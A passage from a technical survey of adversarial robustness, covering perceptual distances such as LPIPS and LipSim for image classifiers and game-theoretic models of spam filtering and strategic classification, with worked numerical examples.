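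To measure the problem, they took digits from the MNIST test set and searched for the closest training image of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts. They used that image to guide changes to the test digit, keeping them within a set radius. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand under the same limits. Forty people then labelled altered and unaltered digits, and a digit counted as changed if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. At an l-infinity radius of 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, the automated search changed 21% of the digits and hand editing changed 26%. At 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%.

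They ran a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at radius 0.4 on these digits. On the automated ones, it kept the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the people only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited ones, it agreed with the people 12% of the time. The proof behind the 87% is mathematically correct, but it covers many digits whose original label no longer applies.

On the digits that had changed class at radius 0.3, an undefended network agreed with the people 33% of the time, while a network trained with PGD at that radius never did. The sample of such digits is small, but Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks at increasing radii and found that agreement with people fell as the radius grew. Even networks trained at radii below 0.1 did worse than an undefended one.

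Such excessive robustness is easy to learn on MNIST because its digits are centred and straightened, so the training set contains few of the in-between shapes that would expose the error. The number of bright pixels, for example, predicts the digit 8 fairly well, even after changes of 0.4, though it has little to do with what makes an 8. Rotating and shifting the training digits weakened this shortcut, but networks trained this way at large radii still did worse than an undefended one.

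A radius of 0.4 is about 13 times the 8/255 usually used for CIFAR-10, so the hand-edited digits are an extreme case. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which anyone had trained networks to withstand such large changes. They expect the problem to appear on photographs once networks become robust enough on them.

### Large pixel changes that a person ignores

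If a picture is black on the left and white on the right, shifting it left by one pixel turns a whole column from black to white. The l-infinity distance is then 1, about 32 times the radius of 8/255, but a person would hardly notice the shift. Small rotations and changes of colour create a similar mismatch.

Attackers can use these changes. StAdv moves pixels short distances along a smooth flow, and ReColorAdv changes an image's colours. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 network with l-infinity PGD. It kept 49.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 but only 4.8% under StAdv. A radius large enough to contain the shifted images would also contain many images that have changed class.

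Training on several norms together doesn't solve this, because none of them covers spatial changes. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore wanted the threat set to contain every image that looks identical to the original to a person. Computing that set would require a person to judge each candidate, so they used a neural network's internal activations as a substitute for human judgment.

### A distance computed from activations

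LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) is the substitute for pixel distance. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) introduced it after comparing many distances with human judgements. People saw a reference image and two distorted versions, and chose the one closer to the reference. Distances between the internal activations of image classifiers predicted these choices much better than earlier formulas. This held for several network designs, and even for networks trained without labels.

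Computing LPIPS takes four steps:

1. Run both images through the same network and record the activations, the outputs of its units, at several layers. Each position in a layer has one activation per channel, so it has a list of numbers.
2. Rescale each list to length 1.
3. Divide each layer's activations by the square root of its number of positions, so that large layers do not dominate, and join everything into one long vector, φ(x).
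4. Take the straight-line distance between the two vectors:

$$d(x_1,x_2) = \|\phi(x_1) - \phi(x_2)\|_2$$

For example, suppose a network has one layer with a single position and two channels. An image with activations (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8) after rescaling. One with activations (6, 8) becomes the same vector, so the distance between them is zero even though every signal is twice as strong. One with activations (4, 3) becomes (0.8, 0.6), which is 0.28 from the other two. LPIPS therefore depends on how strongly the channels respond relative to each other, not on their overall strength. The original version also multiplies the channels by weights fitted to human judgements, but Laidlaw and colleagues left these weights out.

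The threat set contains every image within an LPIPS distance ε of the original. To check whether this distance tracks what people notice, Laidlaw and colleagues paid online workers to compare original images with attacked ones. Each worker saw one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second and then the other image, and said whether the two were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers on seven kinds of attack at three strengths each. LPIPS computed with AlexNet, an early image classifier, had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of pairs workers called different.

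The high correlation is between averages for groups of attacked images, so it is weaker evidence that LPIPS ranks individual images correctly. The workers also judged whether they could see a change, not whether the image still belonged to its class. For example, a patch stuck on a photograph is easy to see but usually doesn't change the image's class, and this threat set mostly excludes such images.

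### Keeping an attack inside the set

PGD finds the best step of a given length and then returns to the ball of allowed inputs. Both operations are easy when distance is measured in pixels but hard with LPIPS, because the length of a step depends on how the network's activations respond to it.

Perceptual PGD, one of two attacks Laidlaw and colleagues built, treats the activations as linear near the current image. If J is the Jacobian of the activations and g is the gradient of the attacker's loss, the best step δ maximises gᵀδ while keeping its approximate LPIPS length, ‖Jδ‖₂, at most η. This step points in the direction (JᵀJ)⁻¹g, which favours changes that raise the loss but barely move the activations. The attack approximates this direction with a few iterations of a standard method for linear equations. It also approximates the projection that keeps the image within the allowed LPIPS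 distance.

The stronger attack, the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA), replaces the limit during the search with a penalty:

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathcal{L}(f(x'), y) - \lambda \max\big(0,\; d(x,x') - \varepsilon\big)$$

Here f is the classifier and 𝓛 is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct one. Sinha and colleagues penalize any change to the input, but LPA's penalty is zero until the image leaves the threat set. LPA starts with λ = 0.01 and multiplies it by ten whenever the search ends outside the set. If the image is still outside after five searches, LPA projects it back.

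### Perceptual adversarial training

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) minimises the worst loss over the LPIPS threat set, as PGD training does over a norm ball. Running the full LPA for every update would take too long, so Laidlaw and colleagues use a shorter version:

1. Add a little random noise to the training image.
2. Compute the gradient of the penalised objective above, with λ rising from 1 to 10 over the course of the attack.
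3. Make a tiny trial move along the gradient, measure the resulting LPIPS distance, and scale the move to the desired LPIPS length. If a trial move of 0.1 changes LPIPS by 0.02, a step of 0.05 in LPIPS needs a move of 0.25.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with shrinking steps, then update the classifier's weights using the final image and its original label.

This version skips the final projection, so some training images lie slightly outside the set. This is harmless in training but would make a test unfair. If the classifier also computes the LPIPS distance, the attack takes 32 forward and backward passes with ten steps, compared with 20 for PGD.

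A defender can instead measure distance with a separate, fixed network, such as AlexNet. When the classifier's own activations define the distance, the threat set changes as the weights change. Training could in principle shrink the set by making the activations more sensitive to small input changes. Laidlaw and colleagues avoided this in their tests by always measuring distance with AlexNet.

The table shows results for CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50, a common network design. PAT used none of the first four attacks in training. The column "All four" gives the share of images classified correctly under all of them.

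| Training | Clean | l-infinity 8/255 | l2 1.0 | Spatial | Recolouring | All four | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD, l-infinity | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD, l2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| All four attacks, worst case | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
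| PAT, own distance | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 21.9% | 2.1% |
| PAT, AlexNet distance | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% | 9.8% |

On ImageNet-100, which keeps every tenth class of ImageNet, the test added an attack on JPEG compression. PAT with its own distance classified 32.5% of images correctly under all five attacks, compared with 12.3% for l2 PGD training and 0.5% for l-infinity PGD training. Its clean accuracy was 72.6%, compared with 75.3% for l2 training and 81.7% for l-infinity training.

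PAT generalises well because LPIPS gives similar distances to attacks that are similarly visible, so a single moderate LPIPS radius covers changes that no moderate pixel radius does. Against l-infinity attacks alone, however, both PAT networks are about 20 points less accurate than the PGD network trained on them. On CIFAR-10, PAT with its own distance barely beats training on the four attacks directly, although it took a quarter of the time and trained on none of them.

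The accuracies in the spatial and recolouring columns may be too high because only one attack method tested each, whereas AutoAttack tested the l-infinity and l2 columns. The network with the AlexNet distance resisted the spatial attack better than a network trained on that attack did (64.5% against 53.9%), which is surprising if the attack was strong in training. The bigger concern is the last column, where every network's accuracy fell below 10% against LPA, which searches the kind of set PAT trains on.

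### Fooling the distance

LPIPS uses a neural network, so an attacker can fool it like other networks. *E-LPIPS* (2019) showed errors in both directions. One attack produced images that were very different from the original but had a small LPIPS distance from it. Another made visually small changes that raised the LPIPS distance to 1.74 times the average distance between two images in the dataset for one version of LPIPS, and 3.12 times for another.

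If LPIPS assigns a large distance to a near-identical image, that image falls outside the threat set, and PAT never trains on it. If it assigns a small distance to a different picture, that picture falls inside the set, and PAT trains the classifier to keep the original label. The second error would create the invariance-based adversarial examples that Tramèr and colleagues found with pixel norms.

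Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, measured how easily a small change to an image can make a distance disagree with human judges. They used 12,227 sets of images, each with a reference and two distorted versions, for which every judge chose the same version as closer to the reference. They then slightly altered that version to try to make the distance favour the other one. Their PGD attack could change each pixel by at most about 4 levels out of 255, and a second attack changed a single pixel. The table counts reversals only among the sets on which the distance originally agreed with the judges. SSIM compares local statistics of the two images, and WaDIQaM-FR and DISTS are other learned distances.

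| Distance | Agreed with people | Reversed by PGD | Reversed by one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| l2 | 79.7% | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 80.8% | 54% | 18% |
| WaDIQaM-FR | 83.3% | 100% | 31% |
| LPIPS with AlexNet | 92.4% | 78% | 82% |
| LPIPS with VGG | 89.8% | 88% | 66% |
| DISTS | 91.3% | 21% | 67% |

The version of LPIPS that agreed best with people, which Laidlaw and colleagues used for their tests, reversed its judgement in most cases under PGD. DISTS agreed with people almost as often and withstood PGD far better, so a metric that is accurate on clean images is not always fragile. But changing a single pixel reversed DISTS's judgement in two thirds of cases.

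Attackers may not need access to the distance function they want to fool. Ghildyal and Liu altered images to fool LPIPS with AlexNet, then tested them on other distance functions. Images made by combining the spatial attack with 20 steps of PGD reversed 43% of the judgements of LPIPS with VGG, 33% for DISTS and 12% for plain l2.

One remedy, from *E-LPIPS*, is to average the distance over many randomly transformed copies of the images, which makes it harder to find one change that fools the distance on all of them. In the paper's own tests, attacks could move images only about a fifth as far from the original as they could with LPIPS. E-LPIPS did less well against the images that Ghildyal and Liu had made to fool LPIPS with AlexNet. The spatial attack alone reversed 21% of its judgements, compared with 6% for LPIPS with VGG. *R-LPIPS* (2023) instead trains the distance on attacked images.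 Neither method comes with a proof of robustness.

### A distance with a provable limit

Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *LipSim*, built a distance whose sensitivity has a proven limit. They started from DreamSim, which combines three large image networks and was the best available match to human judgements. The NIGHTS dataset records which of two variations people found more similar to a reference image, and DreamSim agreed with them 96.2% of the time. After an attack of l2 length 0.5 on the reference image, agreement fell to 46.3%, and at length 2 to 0.9%. Spread evenly over a 64 by 64 colour image, a change of length 0.5 shifts each colour value by little more than one brightness level out of 255.

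LipSim uses a 1-Lipschitz network, so the l2 distance between two output vectors is never larger than the l2 distance between the input images. Ghazanfari and colleagues built it from 1-Lipschitz layers, because a chain of such layers is also 1-Lipschitz. They trained the network to copy DreamSim's outputs on ImageNet, then fine-tuned it on the human choices in NIGHTS.

The network's output f(x) has length 1, and LipSim defines the distance between two images as one minus the inner product of their outputs. If an attacker changes an image by δ, its output moves by at most ‖δ‖₂. Taking the inner product with another vector of length 1 cannot enlarge that movement, so

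$$|d(x_1+\delta,\,x_2) - d(x_1,\,x_2)| \le \|\delta\|_2$$

Setting x₂ equal to x₁ shows that every image within l2 distance r of the original is also within LipSim distance r. An attacker therefore can't give a nearly unchanged image a large LipSim distance from the original, as they can with LPIPS.

For a choice between two variations x₀ and x₁, the certificate also gives the l2 radius within which no change to the reference can reverse the decision:

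$$R = \frac{|d(x,x_0) - d(x,x_1)|}{\|f(x_0) - f(x_1)\|_2}$$

Suppose the reference is at a distance of 0.3 from one variation and 0.5 from the other, and the outputs for the two variations are 0.8 apart. The radius is then 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. A more general rule for Lipschitz classifiers would divide by 2 instead of 0.8 and certify a radius of only 0.1. Dividing by the gap between the outputs gives a larger radius because a change to the reference affects both distances together.

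The proof needs the output to have length 1. LipSim shifts the output so that its length usually exceeds 1, then scales it down to length 1. If the shifted output is shorter than 1, LipSim gives no answer. This never happened on the NIGHTS images, but an attacker who changes the image by ε can shorten the shifted output by up to ε. A defender can guarantee an answer for every change of up to ε only if the original image's shifted output has length at least 1 + ε.

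The limit on sensitivity lowers LipSim's agreement with people on unaltered images. The version that scored best on these images agreed with people 85.6% of the time. An attack of length 0.5 lowered this only to 82.9%, and one of length 3 lowered it to 61.8%. This version's certified scores are much lower, at 62.9% for radius 36/255 (about 0.14) and 11.2% for radius 108/255 (about 0.42). Fine-tuning with a larger margin raised the certified score at the larger radius to 23.5% but lowered agreement on unaltered images to 82.9%. An attacker can reach the larger radius by changing one colour value of one pixel by 108 levels.

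#### What the certificate assumes about people

The certificate proves only that LipSim's choice stays the same for any change within the radius. Judging whether that choice is right requires the human label that NIGHTS gives the unaltered images, and the assumption that people would make the same choice after any such change. That assumption is reasonable for radii this small, but it is still about pixel distance. Ghazanfari and colleagues set out to replace pixel norms as a measure of similarity, but they still need a pixel norm to define which changes are harmless.

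The certificate also doesn't rule out rating two pictures as close when people see them as different. A network that gives every image the same output is 1-Lipschitz, and it rates all pictures as identical. Only the training on human choices discourages this, without guaranteeing that it won't happen. A defender who used LipSim to define a threat set would know that the set contains the l2 ball of the same radius, but not that everything else in it looks like the original.

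### Newer distances and unforeseen attacks

Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, found that robustness need not lower agreement with human perception. They started from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and measured the distance between two images by the angle between its outputs. They fine-tuned the image part of CLIP on ImageNet images attacked within an l-infinity radius of 4/255. One of their methods, which needs no class labels, trains the model to keep its output for each attacked image close to the original model's output for the clean image.

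For one version of CLIP, this raised agreement with people on NIGHTS from 85.1% to 91.1%, without any training on human choices. Agreement rose from 0% to 71.8% under l-infinity attacks of radius 4/255 on the reference image, and from 0.1% to 70.6% under l2 attacks of length 3. Ghazanfari and colleagues measured 61.8% for LipSim under l2 attacks of the same length, but the comparison is rough because separate teams tested the two models.

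The gains were smaller on BAPPS, the dataset behind LPIPS. Agreement rose from 69.1% to 74.1% on unaltered images, but only to 20.3% under l-infinity attacks. Random choice would score 50%, so an attacker can still reverse most of those judgements. Croce and colleagues also tested the distance as a filter that detects unsafe images by their similarity to known ones. Under attacks of radius 8/255, it kept 75% accuracy, while the rival distances fell below 40%. None of these figures is certified.

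Attackers have adopted perceptual distances too. *DASH* (2025) combines several ordinary norm-bounded attacks in stages and learns a weight for each, so that the result fools the classifier and looks unchanged. It reports a success rate 20.63% higher than that of AdvAD, an earlier perceptual attack, with better image quality. Ghildyal and Liu showed that SSIM and LPIPS, two of the quality measures it uses, are easy to mislead, so human judgements would be stronger evidence that the images look unchanged.

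*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) proposes a threat set whose shape depends on the task, instead of one distance for all tasks. The method estimates the boundaries between classes from the training data, and measures a change by how far it moves the image towards one of them. A change of a given size can then count as large in one direction and small in another, which a norm ball doesn't allow. The defender can also give more weight to certain regions of the image, or to confusions between very different classes. This addresses the pineapple and the noise directly, but the quality of the set depends on how accurately the boundaries are estimated. Adaptive attacks and training methods for the new set are still needed, according to the paper.

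*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) adapts an already robust classifier as new attacks become known, instead of trying to anticipate every attack. This avoids having to define what people can see, but the classifier has no specific defence against a new attack until the defender discovers it.

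## Classifiers that anticipate what an attacker gains and pays

Spammers, like fraudsters, don't need to hide their changes from people, so a distance based on human perception is of little use to a spam filter. Spammers are limited by the effort some changes take and the damage others do to the sales pitch. Researchers described attackers in these terms before they used norm balls but, according to Kireev and colleagues, largely abandoned the approach once adversarial images became the main subject.

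### Spam filtering as a game

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modelled spam filtering as a game between a filter's designer and a spammer. The spammer can alter spam but not other people's legitimate mail. Turning a message x into x′ gives the spammer the utility

$$U_A(x') = G\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{the filter passes } x'] - \sum_i W_i(x_i, x_i')$$

where G is the gain from getting a spam message through and Wᵢ is the cost of changing feature i. The designer has separate utilities. In the experiments, a correct decision earns 1, a missed spam message costs 1, and blocking a legitimate message costs 10, 100 or 1,000.

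A natural aim would be an equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. Dalvi and colleagues prove that one exists if every possible change has the same cost and all others are impossible. Finding it requires the exact probability of every message, and for general costs they expect the problem to be intractable. They analyse three moves instead:

1. The designer trains an ordinary filter on mail that nobody has tampered with.
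2. For each spam message that the filter blocks, the spammer finds the cheapest change that gets it through, and makes the change if it costs less than G.
3. The designer builds a new filter that expects these changes.

The ordinary filter is naive Bayes, which treats each word as a separate piece of evidence. Words more common in spam get positive scores, words more common in legitimate mail get negative ones, and the filter blocks a message if its total exceeds a threshold. A spammer whose message is 3 points over the threshold can get it through by adding two words with scores of −2 and −1.5. Finding the set of changes that reduces the spammer's utility least is NP-hard when the changes vary in score and in lost utility, but rounding the scores makes the problem manageable.

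For the third move, the designer works out how common each message will be among spam after the spammer has acted. If A(x) is the message that the spammer sends in place of x, then

$$P_A(x'\mid \text{spam}) = \sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'} P(x\mid\text{spam})$$

Suppose a sixth of all mail is spam, and one message that gets past an ordinary filter makes up 1% of spam and 0.5% of legitimate mail. The ordinary filter gives it a 29% probability of being spam. If the spammer would turn another 30% of spam into this message, it would make up 31% of spam, and the probability would rise to 93%. With a penalty of 10 for blocking legitimate mail, the designer should block anything above about 85%, so a filter that anticipates these changes blocks the message.

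Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The spammer's gain was 20, which was enough to justify up to 20 added words, 200 added characters or 20 synonym replacements, depending on the scenario. The table shows the errors at a penalty of 10.

| Spammer's changes | Ordinary filter: spam missed | Ordinary filter: legitimate mail blocked | New filter: spam missed | New filter: legitimate mail blocked |
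|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 2 | – | – |
| Adds words, equal cost | 481 | 2 | 93 | 0 |
| Adds words, cost by length | 477 | 2 | 94 | 0 |
| Replaces words with synonyms | 408 | 2 | 164 | 1 |

Adding words defeated the ordinary filter completely, while the new filter caught about as much spam as if nobody had attacked. The attack also helped the new filter avoid blocking legitimate mail. A message that looks mildly suspicious is probably legitimate, because a spammer would have disguised it.

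These are best-case results, because the simulated spammer made exactly the changes the new filter's model predicted. Each side also knew the other's costs and gains, and the spammer believed the ordinary filter was still in use. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep adapting, the filter's utility alternated between two values without settling. Innocent words that spammers added in one round became evidence of spam, so spammers dropped them, which made the words look innocent again.

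### Finding a cheap evasion by trial and error

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called it unrealistic to assume that the attacker knows the classifier perfectly. Their attacker can only submit messages and see which ones the filter blocks. The attacker starts with one blocked message, one that passes, and an ideal message xᵃ that they would send if there were no filter. The cost of sending x instead is

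$$a(x) = \sum_i a_i\,|x_i - x_i^a|$$

where aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. The attacker wants a passing message whose cost is close to the minimum, and doesn't need to learn the whole classifier. Lowd and Meek count this as feasible if the number of queries grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of features and the length of the numbers that describe the classifier and the starting messages.

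For a linear classifier with continuous features, the attack works as follows:

1. Start from the blocked message and change one feature at a time to match the passing one. The feature that flips the answer has a nonzero weight, and the direction of the change gives its sign.
2. Adjust that feature by repeated halving until the message is almost on the boundary, then move it one unit away.
3. From there, change each other feature until the answer flips. The shorter the distance, the larger the feature's weight.
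4. Pick the feature with the most weight per unit of cost, and change only that feature of the ideal message until it passes.

Changing one feature is enough to evade the classifier at the lowest cost, because both the score and the cost are sums over the features. The two-feature classifier from the opening section has weights of 2 and −1 and a margin of 1 at the input (1, 0.5). If both features cost 1 per unit, the attacker should lower x₁ by 0.5. That costs 0.5, while raising x₂ by 1 would cost 1. If x₁ costs 3 per unit, lowering it by 0.5 costs 1.5, so the attacker should raise x₂ instead. Lowd and Meek prove that the attack gets within any chosen factor 1 + ε of the lowest possible cost.

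Features such as "contains this word" are either on or off, so the attacker can't approach the boundary in small steps. Even deciding whether a given word ever affects the classifier's answer is NP-complete. But if every change counts equally, the attacker can find a passing message with at most twice the minimum number of changes from the ideal message, without learning the weights. The attacker starts from a message that already passes and keeps undoing a change, or replacing two changes with one, until no such step leaves a message that passes.

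Lowd and Meek ran this attack on two linear filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. When the attacker could use the 1,000 most common words, the median attack took about 25,000 queries and changed 34 words against naive Bayes. Against a maximum entropy filter, which is equivalent to logistic regression, it took about 10,000 queries and changed 12 words. The median cost was about 11% above the minimum, and the worst was 50% above it. With a 23,000-word dictionary, the median number of queries rose to 261,000 and 119,000, but the evasions had lower costs. These figures exclude the 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% against the maximum entropy filter in which the attack found no word that changed the filter's decision.

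A provider could notice thousands of test messages, and a filter that is retrained often might change before the attack finishes. Lowd and Meek left open how well their attack works against changing filters. But they designed it to be easy to analyse rather than to use few messages, so a skilled attacker could need far fewer.

### Publishing a rule that people will game

Dalvi and colleagues let the designer respond to the attacker. In *Strategic Classification* (2015), Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues have the designer publish a classifier first, and people then change their features to suit it. This fits lenders and schools, whose applicants may know the rules. In their example, the number of books in a child's home predicts success at school, but if a school used it for admissions, parents could buy books that no one reads.

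In the formal game, f is the published classifier, and h(x) is the correct label for a person with original features x. Both take the value 1 for "accept" and −1 for "reject". The person chooses new features

$$\Delta(x) = \arg\max_y\; \big[f(y) - c(x,y)\big]$$

where c(x, y) is the cost of changing x to y. Acceptance raises f from −1 to 1, so people change their features if they can reach an accepted point for less than 2. Otherwise they stay where they are. The designer wants f(Δ(x)) to equal h(x) as often as possible. The correct label depends on the original features, because unread books don't make a better student.

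Finding the best f is hard in general, but not when the cost is separable, which means that it has the form

$$c(x,y) = \max\{0,\; c_2(y) - c_1(x)\}$$

Here c₁ assigns a number to each starting point and c₂ assigns one to each destination. If having 100 books costs $500 more than having 50, then moving from 50 to 100 costs $500 and moving from 100 to 50 is free. The definition also requires every value of c₁ to be a value of c₂, so that everyone has a free option.

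With a separable cost, the best rule is a threshold on c₂. A person at x can reach an accepted point y if c₂(y) is less than c₁(x) + 2. Only the accepted point with the lowest c₂ matters, because anyone who can reach another accepted point can also reach this one. If its c₂ value is s, the people who end up accepted are exactly those with c₁(x) > s − 2. Every rule with the same s therefore accepts the same people, so the designer can accept everyone with c₂(y) ≥ s. The designer finds the cut-off on c₁ that best separates the labelled examples, adds 2 to get s, and publishes the resulting rule.

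### A loan cut-off with numbers

Suppose a bank knows that applicants with an original credit score of 600 or more repay their loans and the rest don't. A loan is worth $1,000 to every applicant. Raising their score costs an applicant $30 per point and doesn't make them more likely to repay.

Up to 33 points are worth buying, because 33 cost $990 and 34 cost $1,020. If the bank publishes a cut-off of 600, everyone with an original score of at least 567 gets a loan, including those from 567 to 599, who won't repay. If it publishes 633 instead, an applicant at 600 buys 33 points and gets the loan, while one at 599 would need 34 and doesn't buy them. The bank then makes the right decision on every applicant.

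Good borrowers pay for the bank's perfect accuracy. An applicant with a score of 600 pays $990 to get a loan worth $1,000, and one with a score of 610 pays $690. If nobody gamed the score, the bank could recognize both as good borrowers without this spending. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) adds a penalty for such harm to the training objective, and reports that a mild penalty improves outcomes for people with little or no loss of accuracy.

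### What the designer can guarantee

Hardt and colleagues prove that a designer who knows the cost function but has only m labelled examples can still get close to the best possible accuracy after gaming. For a single classification task, the accuracy is within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ if

$$2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(m+1)}{m}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{8m}} \le \frac{\varepsilon}{8}$$

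By this formula, getting within five percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 1.75 million examples. The number of features doesn't matter, because only the cut-off is left to learn. The algorithm is also fast even when h is too complicated to learn efficiently, because gaming blurs the details that would make learning hard.

The guarantee for the designer's rule is relative to the best rule under gaming, which may itself be poor. If credit scores stopped at 620, for example, the bank could not publish a cut-off of 633. Its highest possible cut-off, 620, would let in everyone from 587 upwards.

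For general costs, probably no efficient method can get very close to the best accuracy. Hardt and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard, even if the designer knows every person's correct label and the cost behaves like an ordinary distance. Their proof uses only two costs, 1.5 and 2.5, and only moves at the lower cost are worth making. The margin of error in the theorem shrinks as the population grows, so an efficient method could still exist that falls short of the best accuracy by a fixed few percentage points.

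Any cost function on a finite population can be written as the minimum of several separable ones, and the threshold method extends to such minimums. But the method's running time grows exponentially with the number of separable functions, which can be very large.

### When the assumptions fail

The guarantee assumes that the designer knows the cost function, that people choose the response that maximises their utility, and that they can see the rule. The loan example shows how much the guarantee depends on each assumption.

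#### The cost is wrong

The table shows what happens if the bank publishes 633 but a point does not cost $30.

| True cost per point | Points worth buying | Lowest original score approved | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 49 | 584 | Lends to bad borrowers at 584–599 |
| $30 | 33 | 600 | None |
| $60 | 16 | 617 | Rejects good borrowers at 600–616 |

Kireev and colleagues, whose fraud defence limits the attacker's profit, point out that a defender needs only a lower bound on the attacker's costs. That holds when only attackers change their inputs. In the loan example, good borrowers also have to buy points, so a bank that underestimates the cost of points will set the cut-off too high and reject some good borrowers.

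One cut-off can't suit two groups with different costs. If some applicants pay $30 per point and others pay $60, the first group needs a cut-off of 633 and the second needs 616. *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification* (2024) gives an algorithm that finds a nearly optimal classifier for a small number of groups whose costs are separable and satisfy some extra conditions.

Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 7,076 posts, half of them spam, from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They gave the algorithm a distorted version of the spammers' costs and made the true costs non-separable by adding a squared-distance term. The method still beat a standard linear classifier, even when spammers could change their posts only a little. They acknowledge that the cost coefficients were rather arbitrary, so the test shows that the method tolerates errors in an invented cost function,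 but not how well a designer could estimate a real one.

*Strategic Classification Made Practical* repeated this experiment with a method that can learn from any convex cost function, not just separable ones. Accuracy was 81% without gaming. When people gamed a classifier that ignored gaming, accuracy was about 54%, barely better than guessing. Training with the correct cost function restored accuracy to about 80% when the weight on the squared-distance term was at least 0.2.

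#### Not everyone responds

Dalvi and colleagues expect real attackers to act suboptimally, and some applicants may not game the score at all. Suppose credit scores are spread evenly and only some applicants buy points. With a cut-off of 633, the bank rejects the good borrowers from 600 to 632 who don't buy any. With a cut-off of 600, it accepts the bad borrowers from 567 to 599 who do. Each range covers 33 scores, so the higher cut-off makes fewer mistakes only if more than half of the applicants buy points. No cut-off in between is better than both.

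#### People cannot see the rule

The higher cut-off of 633 works only if applicants know about it. If the bank keeps it secret and applicants believe the cut-off is 600, an applicant at 610 doesn't pay to raise their score, and the bank rejects a good borrower. An applicant at 590 spends $300 to reach 600 and still doesn't get a loan.

A secret cut-off of 600 would work well until someone discovered it. Hardt and colleagues don't consider secrecy a robust solution, because rules leak, outsiders can infer them from decisions, and the law sometimes requires transparency. Someone who could submit test applications would need at most eight to find a cut-off between 500 and 700 by repeatedly halving the range. Lowd and Meek's results show that hiding a linear filter with many features slows an attacker but does not stop one who can keep testing it.

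#### People want different outcomes

Hardt and colleagues assume that everyone wants acceptance equally. Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues (2020), in *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification*, give each person a preference r, which can be negative. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, some people with paid leave wanted a test, while some people without it feared losing income and preferred to avoid one. Each person chooses the features z that maximise

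$$r\cdot\mathbf{1}[h(z)=1] - c(z;x)$$

where h is now the classifier. If r is 1 for everyone, this is the game of Hardt and colleagues with a different scale. If everyone prefers the wrong label with equal strength, it is the usual adversarial setting, where the threat set contains every change that costs no more than success is worth.

The number of training examples needed depends on the strategic VC-dimension, which is the largest number of people to whom rules in the chosen class can give every combination of labels after everyone has responded. For separable costs it is at most 2 with any class of rules, provided nobody is indifferent. For linear classifiers on d features, it is at most d + 1 if the cost of a change is a norm and is the same for everyone. This matches the result of Cullina and colleagues for attackers in a norm ball, so mixed motives do not raise the limit on the number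 of examples. If costs can differ between people without restriction, the dimension can be infinite with only two features, and then no number of examples guarantees a good classifier for every possible population.

Mixed motives do make the computation harder. Sundaram and colleagues study cases in which some linear classifier is correct on every training example after gaming. If changes cost everyone the same, an efficient algorithm can find such a classifier when everyone who should be rejected wants acceptance at least as much as anyone who should be accepted. A loan worth $1,000 to every applicant meets this condition. If some good borrowers want the loan more than some bad ones do, finding the classifier is NP-hard in general. This hardness result covers only training that minimises errors on the training examples, and Sundaram and colleagues leave open whether another method could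 be efficient.

#### The classifier is not linear

Most of this research uses linear classifiers because a person's best response then has a closed-form solution, like the worst-case input in the opening section. *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2026) reports little progress on non-linear models in general. One earlier method, which has been applied to recurrent networks, requires the model to be convex in its inputs, and most neural networks are not.

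In *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers*, Geary, Gao and Gouk (2025) compute each person's best response by optimising the Lagrangian dual of that person's problem. The dual replaces a constraint with a penalty, much as Sinha and colleagues did with distance. Geary and colleagues report that this method reproduces the known answers for linear classifiers and works for training and testing non-linear ones.

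Some limits remain even with better computation. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers*, show that neural networks, which can approximate any pattern on fixed data, lose this ability when people change their data in response. For example, suppose a lender wants to accept only applicants with an original score from 600 to 610, and raising or lowering a score costs $30 per point. Accepting even one score attracts everyone within 33 points on either side, so the lender ends up accepting applicants with at least 67 original scores, or no one. No classifier, however flexible, can accept only the 11 scores the lender wants.

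### Modelling an attacker the defender does not know

A defender who doesn't know the attacker's costs and gains can assign probabilities to them. Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks*, take this Bayesian approach because, in security, attackers try to hide such information. When the defender receives an input x′ that someone may have altered, the procedure is:

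1. Draw a possible original input x from a model of untampered data, and draw a class for it.
2. If the class is harmless, leave x as it is. Otherwise, draw the attacker's gains and beliefs about the classifier from the defender's distributions, and compute the attack that maximises the attacker's expected utility.
3. Keep x if the result matches x′ or comes close enough. Otherwise discard it.
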